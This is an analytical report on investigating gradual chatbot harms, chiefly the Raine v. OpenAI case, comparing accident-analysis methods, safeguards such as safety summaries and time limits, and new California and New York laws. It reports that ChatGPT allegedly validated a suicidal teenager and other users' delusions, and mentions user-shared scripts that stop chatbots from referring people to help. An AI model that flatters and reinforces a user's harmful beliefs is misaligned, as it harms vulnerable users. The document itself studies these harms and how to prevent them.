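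The phase list raises questions about supervision. Did anyone at OpenAI see the number of flagged messages rise? Did anything change when a user whose age was on record began spending half the night on the product? How did OpenAI test the model, given that it changed the model's rules on self-harm twice in nine months?

The complaint partly answers the last question. Citing OpenAI's safety documentation for a later model, GPT-5, the lawyers say that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. They infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. The longer tests may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole difference.

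The resulting recommendations are to test models in long conversations, review any rule change before release, and look for trends over weeks. An investigator could also suggest telling parents roughly how late at night a child is using the product. Such measures might have helped Raine as early as December, about four months before he died, but they would also affect a great many people who were never in danger.

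No entry in either list explains why ChatGPT was so ready to validate what Raine wrote. If that readiness was much the same in every session, as in the worked example of a growing belief, it was not an event that either list could record.

### What the lists keep and what they lose

Both lists preserve the order of events, which matters when people dispute what came first. Both record missed chances, and the phase list also records changes to the product. PolitiFact describes the case of Zane Shamblin, a Texas student who died by suicide at 23. His family says that he talked to ChatGPT about recipes and coursework until OpenAI released GPT-4o, after which the exchanges became intensely emotional. If many people's logs changed in the same way in the same few weeks, it would be hard to attribute the change to the users.

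The lists are much worse at recording rate. *Raine v. OpenAI* gives figures for January, March and April, and argues that Adam Raine's use soared after the rule change of 12 February. But the three monthly figures would look the same if the increase had begun in late January. A weekly count would show which came first, and both OpenAI and the family have the data.

The rate also depends on what people count. At 300 chats a day, with 17% containing self-harm language, Raine would have had about 350 such chats a week in April, while OpenAI's software was flagging just over 20 messages a week. The lawyers may have counted ChatGPT's messages as well as his, or used a broader definition, or the software may have missed most of what they found. An entry reading "self-harm messages increase" is true by either measure, but the two measures imply very different amounts of warning for the company.

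A list of events also obscures the dose, or total amount of conversation. An average of 3.7 hours a day comes to about 115 hours in March, which the phase list covers in one line. According to the complaint, the traffic eventually exceeded 650 messages a day. In one Vioxx trial, the extra risk showed up after eighteen months of use. If harm from conversation depends on the total amount in a similar way, a list of dated moments is a poor way to look for it.

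Mutual reinforcement is even harder to record. ChatGPT told Raine that his brother knew only the side Raine let him see. According to the transcript that PolitiFact saw, Raine had just written much the same thing, that his brother was friends with what Raine showed him. ChatGPT repeated the idea and added that it had seen everything and was still his friend. An investigator who lists only the reply makes ChatGPT look like the source of the idea. Listing both messages is fairer, but it still reduces a cycle to two events, and Raine may have picked up the idea from an earlier reply.

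Finally, the lists leave out uneventful sessions. The complaint says that 67% of Raine's conversations included mental health themes, so about a third did not. Neither list includes any of that third after the homework in September, although those conversations could show whether ordinary use continued alongside the conversations about mental health and whether a quiet day affected the next one.

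### What the later steps recover

CAST's later steps make up for some of this. The second step, modelling the control structure, covers the uneventful sessions well because every session took place under the same instructions, memory settings and monitoring. An investigator can describe these shared conditions without listing each session.

Leveson's earlier work supports separating events from standing conditions. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson recalls applying her three levels of causes to eight aerospace accidents and finding that separating the levels made it easier to spot conditions related to several or all of the events. ChatGPT's readiness to validate users is such a condition.

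In the third step, the analyst asks what each controller believed, which adds people who hardly appear in the log. Raine's mother appears on neither list, except through his report that nobody else knew. An article in the Oman Observer reports that the family saw his grades improve, that he went to the gym with his brother almost every night, and that he was looking forward to going back to school. He is smiling in family photographs taken weeks before he died. He had become a night owl once he could set his own schedule, so his late nights had an innocent explanation. His parents' incorrect process model was consistent with the feedback they had.

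When harm is gradual, describing a process model once for each phase works better than following Leveson's advice to describe it at each important event. The parents probably believed much the same things on 1 March as on 20 March, and no single event would have prompted an investigator to ask what they believed on either date.

CAST's fourth step includes controls that weakened over time. The TJX analysts put the message about encryption there, and an investigator of Raine's death would do the same with the two changes to OpenAI's rules.

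None of CAST's five steps requires weekly figures, however, so the analysis omits rate and dose unless the investigator adds them. That isn't hard with the chat log. A graph beside the list of events could show weekly hours of use, the share of messages about self-harm, and the number of nights with use after 2 a.m. To show how strongly the user and the chatbot reinforced each other, the investigator would also need a model of the feedback loop, which is why Couturier went beyond CAST.

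### Choosing a few messages from thousands

Leveson's three-level model separated events from conditions but gave little help in deciding which events to include. An investigator who has a chat log and already knows about a death will base that choice on hindsight.

In late 2024, according to the complaint, Raine wrote that he saw life as meaningless. ChatGPT explained absurdism and nihilism and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family, loved them, and wanted to see how their lives turned out. Someone who knows the outcome will focus on the first message, but a clinician reading the exchange at the time might have given his answer as much weight, because it gives a reason for living. A list of only warning signs would include the first message but not the second, making his decline look steadier than it was.

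The difficulty remains if software chooses the events. Of the 377 messages that the moderation software flagged, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. An investigator could list 23 messages or all 377, depending on the threshold, and neither list would include the last photograph, which scored 0%.

Several precautions would help:

- **Write the selection rules first.** An investigator could decide to include the first disclosure of each kind, every change of model or rules, and the largest weekly changes in use, before reading the last month.
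- **Use a reader who doesn't know the outcome.** A clinician could read the log up to certain dates and write down what they would have done. This works only if the log is one of several and the others ended well, and it would be difficult with a case as famous as Raine's.
- **Add sessions chosen at random.** A few from each month would show what an ordinary evening looked like.
- **Look for the same messages elsewhere.** If thousands of users wrote that life is meaningless and came to no harm, the message is a poor warning sign by itself. Only the company could check this.

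All of these need the full log, which the court has under seal. OpenAI says it also limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. That is a reasonable way to treat a dead boy's private messages, but it means that people outside the case can choose events only from what two opposing sides have already selected.

To explain a reply from February, an investigator would need to know, besides what is in the log, which version of the model wrote it, what instructions the model had that day and what the memory feature had stored by then. The investigator would also need a record of who at the company looked at the account, and when, to tell whether staff failed to act on a chance to intervene or never knew they had one.

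### Why the acute moments still matter

Despite these problems, dropping the list and describing only trends would be a mistake, because acute moments are often when somebody can still step in. A graph would show that March was a bad month for Raine, but only his message of 27 March, sent 15 days before he died, shows that he wanted his family to find out and stop him.

Some acute moments never appear in the chat log. Another lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that in August 2025 the company's automated system flagged a user for activity involving mass-casualty weapons and deactivated his account. According to the complaint, a staff member reviewed the account the next day, decided that the deactivation was a mistake and restored access without restrictions. The complaint also says that the account contained conversation titles about violence and the names of people he was stalking. If that is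 right, an investigator can examine a specific decision that a weekly average would hide, and ask what the reviewer could see, how long the review took and what rules applied.

Dated events also protect against vagueness. If an investigator blames everything that happened over seven months, nobody in particular has to answer for it, and a company can attribute any death to many complex factors. A dated entry is either right or wrong, and witnesses can respond to it.

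However, acute moments shouldn't decide where the list begins and ends, since recommendations drawn only from the final night help only people who reach that point. Some cases also have few acute moments. In Stein-Erik Soelberg's case, the useful entries would be changes of state, such as the first time ChatGPT allegedly agreed that his mother was spying on him, which turned a general conspiracy into a danger to a particular person. By contrast, if Mathias Habib's father is right that there were only a few conversations, the list for his case might consist of one direct question about suicide and very little else.

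### How other methods would handle the same record

CAST is one of several methods for analysing accidents in whole systems, and relatively few journal articles use it. *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, reviews 73 journal articles published between 1990 and mid-2018. Six used STAMP or CAST, 20 used AcciMap, four used FRAM and the other 43 used a scheme for classifying human error. The review leaves out conference papers and industry reports, where much of the work on CAST appears. Most of the studies combined their main method with another, so adding a graph or a simulation to CAST would not be unusual. The studies also found more contributory factors at the level of staff and equipment than at higher levels, so even these methods seem to lead investigators towards the people nearest the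 accident.

A *system dynamics* simulation can directly represent rate, dose and reinforcement, which the list of events records least well. It can also include the delay that made Vioxx so dangerous. The list can record a single message that a smooth curve would miss, such as the one of 27 March, so the two methods complement each other.

*AcciMap*, which Jens Rasmussen and a colleague developed, is a diagram of decisions and conditions at six levels, from government down to equipment and surroundings, with lines showing how they influenced one another. An investigator could put the February rule change at the company management level and draw lines from it to many months of replies, which would show at a glance that one decision affected every session. But a line looks the same whether the influence lasted a minute or half a year. AcciMap also has no standard list of failures to check for,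 so it helps less than CAST does in noticing a missing control.

*FRAM* focuses on normal work, so an investigator can begin without choosing any events. For each function, such as replying to a distressed user, the investigator asks about six things, including its inputs, the time available and what controls it. The investigator then looks at how normal variations in several functions might combine. But a chat log shows only one user's side of that work.

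The closest match to the phase list comes from medicine. After a patient dies by suicide, clinicians may review the whole course of care, including each appointment, assessment and change of treatment, and any gaps between them. Their records have an advantage over a chat log because at each appointment someone was trying to find out how the patient was. Comparing two assessments can reveal a decline even if nothing dramatic happened in between.

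A chat log has no such assessments, but an investigator could approximate them by splitting the months into fortnights and having a clinician rate the user's condition in each one from the messages alone. The ratings would depend on what the user chose to type, and two clinicians might well disagree, but the list of events would at least include the fortnights in which nothing seemed to happen.

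## Which safeguards act on a whole run of conversations, and do they work?

When a chatbot refuses a request or gives out a hotline number, it is reacting to one message. That may help at the time, but it does little about a decline that takes months.

A safeguard can act on a run of conversations only if something carries over between them, such as a note about the user, a clock that counts hours of use, or a person who has read the log. Where it acts on the feedback loop also matters. Some safeguards make the chatbot less ready to validate the user, which lowers the loop gain in every session. Others only interrupt a session, or call for help once the danger is obvious.

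### Notes on earlier conversations

In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger written by a specially trained model. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. If a user describes a plan to hurt himself on Monday and asks an innocent-sounding question in a new conversation on Tuesday, the note should make ChatGPT more careful. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them to personalise replies.

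The notes address a gap, because a company can hold months of a user's history while the chatbot has no access to it. OpenAI says safe responses across separate conversations improved on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, safe responses in cases of harm to others improved by only 16%. These figures come from internal tests on conversations designed to resemble dangerous ones, and OpenAI again gave no starting rates.

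The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score could reflect trivial errors in most notes or serious errors in a minority. A note that wrongly records a suicide plan would carry over into the user's later conversations.

A bigger limitation is that the notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Allan Brooks, who thought he had broken online encryption, would probably never have had a note. Stein-Erik Soelberg's published chats contained no specific talk of killing anyone, so a note might have come late or not at all. The closest independent evidence on delusions is the experiment in *AI Psychosis*, where several model families did better when they received a score for delusional language.

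### Switching models and clearing the history

A company can also switch a worrying conversation to a different model. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would start sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models.

Experiments that replay old conversations to new models in effect test this idea independently. In the one by Nicholls and colleagues, the two safest models tried to get the user to seek help despite what an earlier model had told him. DelusionEval was less encouraging, since GPT-5.4 did worse at discouraging self-harm when it took over a long conversation.

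Switching models can work, but only if the new model is good and the switch comes early. A switch triggered by acute distress comes near the end of the loop. Using the better model from the start would lower the gain throughout the conversation, but then a company might as well give that model to everyone.

Clearing the history is a cruder safeguard. GPT-5.4's results suggest that a reset might have prevented about a quarter of its failures to discourage self-harm, assuming that the conversations with and without the earlier messages were comparable. But a reset would remove the evidence that led the safer models in the other experiment to intervene more firmly. So whether it helps depends on the model, and a company would have to check again after each update.

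It would make more sense to drop the chatbot's own affirmations and keep the warning signs. Turning off ordinary memory while keeping safety summaries comes close to this.

### Reminders and time limits

Reminders are the easiest duration-based safeguard to add. OpenAI added prompts to take a break to ChatGPT in August 2025, and California and New York require reminders in some circumstances. BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) quotes a supporter who argues that reminding users their companion is an AI "interrupts that process" of growing attached to it.

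That is plausible for someone who has half-forgotten he is talking to software, but less so for people in a delusional spiral. Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT over three weeks, so a reminder every three hours would have reached him up to a hundred times. But he believed ChatGPT was right about his mathematics without ever thinking it was human. Soelberg believed the chatbot had gained a soul, and a notice that it was not human would not have contradicted him.

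A reminder that appears after three hours also misses people who use a chatbot heavily in shorter sessions. Somebody who talks to one for two hours every night for a year may never see the reminder.

Time limits do more, because they reduce the total amount of conversation. In the worked example, a growing belief starts to fade once validation falls by more than a third. A limit of two hours a day would have cut Raine's alleged average for March 2025 by nearly half. If validation rises and falls with time spent, which is a big assumption, such a limit could make a growing belief fade.

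Most of the decline in Salmani and Lewis's experiment came within six replies, which takes minutes, so a one-hour limit would not prevent that kind of drift. If the user returns to the same conversation the next day, all the chatbot's earlier agreement is still in its input, so a time limit works better when combined with a reset.

Users can get around limits by opening another account or using another company's chatbot. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing OpenAI similarly complain that some of its guardrails are easy to bypass.

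Character.AI first capped open-ended chats for users under 18 at two hours a day, then ended them in November 2025. Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Ending or suspending access removes the feedback loop, but only for users the company knows are minors.

### Alerts and human review

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, turn off memory and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If the software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. In August 2025, OpenAI was already considering an equivalent for adults, in which the user names a trusted person in advance.

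An alert responds at or near the end of the loop. It can bring back people whose disagreement or concern had dropped out of the user's life, but it doesn't make the chatbot less agreeable. For *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who had joined other suicide-prevention specialists in a letter to chatbot companies. They argued that most suicidal crises are brief and that contact with another person during them can prevent deaths. If they are right, a late response can still save a life, but it has to arrive within hours.

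The specialists praised OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction but called them "not nearly enough". Whiteside also describes scripts that suicidal people share online for getting a chatbot to act as a therapist and never refer the user to anyone. Such a script could defeat a safeguard that relies on the chatbot's own replies. Separate software that reads the conversation doesn't take instructions from the user, so it should be harder to disable.

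Human review is expensive. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 1.2 million users a week who, by OpenAI's estimate, may be suicidal would take about 5,000 full-time reviewers, and ten minutes is too short to read months of messages. In practice, software has to decide which cases a person sees. Reviewers can also make mistakes, as OpenAI's staff allegedly did when they restored the account flagged over mass-casualty weapons.

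### False alarms, secrecy and losing a companion

Clinicians find it hard to predict suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a Partnership on AI workshop held at OpenAI's New York offices, quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre. He estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years. Even a monitor as good as a clinician would therefore flag mostly people who were going to survive. Many of them would still welcome help, so not all of these flags would be false alarms, but the low rate is a good reason to make the first response gentle.

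Saltz and Leibowicz write that past suicide attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, and that most AI systems have no access to that history. This supports keeping some record across conversations. But they stress that people move towards a crisis and back, sometimes within one conversation. An old note can therefore mislead, so OpenAI's decision to let its summaries expire seems sensible.

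The response to an alert can also do harm. Calling emergency services is often fraught, particularly for minority groups at higher risk of police violence, and some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. Someone who fears either outcome may stop confiding in the chatbot.

Withdrawing a chatbot can hurt people too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the older model protested so strongly that the company restored it for subscribers within days. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot that cuts off someone in crisis may harm them by abandoning them. Anthropic seems to have considered this risk in August 2025, when it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations but told them not to do so with users who might be about to harm themselves.

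A strict time limit has the same problem. A child who mentions suicide in the 58th minute of a one-hour session needs to be connected with a person before the session ends, and a time limit alone doesn't do that.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). An earlier version would have covered every user. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would also have required companies to take reasonable steps against chatbots that encourage people to use them more. The legislature dropped that requirement, which was the one closest to the cause of the feedback loop.

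On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). New York already had a law on AI companions and added a stricter one for minors on 28 October.

| Law | Users it protects | Rule on time | Rule on memory | Records |
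|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Known minors for reminders, everyone for crisis referrals | Break reminder every three hours | None | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Under-18s | One hour at a stretch and two hours a day by default, from July 2027 | Off by default, with a looser rule from age 16 | Some self-harm conversations, for three years |
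| New York companion law | Everyone | Notice at the start and every three hours that the user is not talking to a human | None | None |
| New York law on unsafe features | Under-18s | None | No use of health or personal matters from earlier sessions, or from more than 12 hours ago | None |

Adam's Law comes closest to a set of controls on the whole loop. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), only a parent can change the default limits, and a child with no linked parent account must keep them. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively, claiming a special understanding of them, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging them from taking breaks. In principle, the rule on flattery would lower the loop's gain in every session.

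However, the memory rule lets a company leave memory on by default for users aged 16 and over if it has effective controls to keep its safety measures from degrading, such as preventing the chatbot from recalling earlier conversations about risky topics. Raine was 16, so the law named after him might not have required the company to turn off memory by default for him.

California also appears set to go six months without requiring break reminders for minors, unless the legislature or a court reads the law differently. Adam's Law removes the three-hour reminder for minors from SB 243. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* gives 1 January 2027 as the date Adam's Law takes effect, but most of the new duties start on 1 July.

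New York's older law, as published in the State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), also protects adults, but its notice doesn't have to suggest a break. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, and users cannot sue under the law.

The newer law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans flattery and sycophancy towards minors outright. The rule applies to individual outputs, so it would catch a gushing reply more easily than a chatbot that is slightly too agreeable every time. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Developers will have to guess where that line is until the attorney general or the courts clarify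 it.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago, with no exception for safety. Read literally, this rule would stop ChatGPT from using a safety summary about a 15-year-old who had talked about suicide the day before. California avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. New York's attorney general can make rules under the law and could perhaps fix the problem that way.

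### Could an investigator get the whole record?

None of these four laws requires a company to keep a user's whole conversation history or give it to an accident investigator. SB 243's yearly report contains only the number of crisis referrals and a description of the company's protocols, with no information about individual users. A hundred referrals could mean a hundred people referred once or, as OpenAI says of Raine, one person referred more than a hundred times. Only the second suggests that the referrals aren't working.

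Adam's Law goes further, but only for children. If a company has notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must keep any conversation that indicates self-harm or a risk of it. It must keep these conversations for at least three years in an exportable form, and may not delete the account during that time. But it doesn't have to keep the earlier months of homework help, flattery or late-night conversations, which someone investigating gradual harm would most want to see.

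The trigger also has a weakness, because the law lets a company that finds an imminent threat either tell the parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. A company that chose the crisis line might have no duty to preserve anything until it learned of serious harm.

In 2026, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version of the bill that defined an "ephemeral mode", which would have permanently deleted conversations within 48 hours. This would have protected children's privacy but destroyed most of the evidence available to investigators in a case like Raine's. The final law has no such mode.

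Adam's Law requires independent audits of companies' safeguards, with the first due by January 2029 for products already on the market. The audit reports must describe the tests companies ran to see whether their safeguards work, which could eventually provide the independent evidence that is scarce now. But any full report the attorney general receives is confidential, the public will get only a high-level summary, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

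For now, chat logs mostly become public through lawsuits and through survivors such as Brooks who share their own. Parents in California can also request their child's personal information under the state's privacy law. These sources may not include what the company stored alongside the conversation, such as safety summaries. A safety summary would be especially useful to an investigator using CAST because it is close to a written version of the chatbot's process model, showing what information the chatbot had when it replied. OpenAI keeps these summaries for only a limited time, and it is unclear whether Adam's Law would count them as conversation records.
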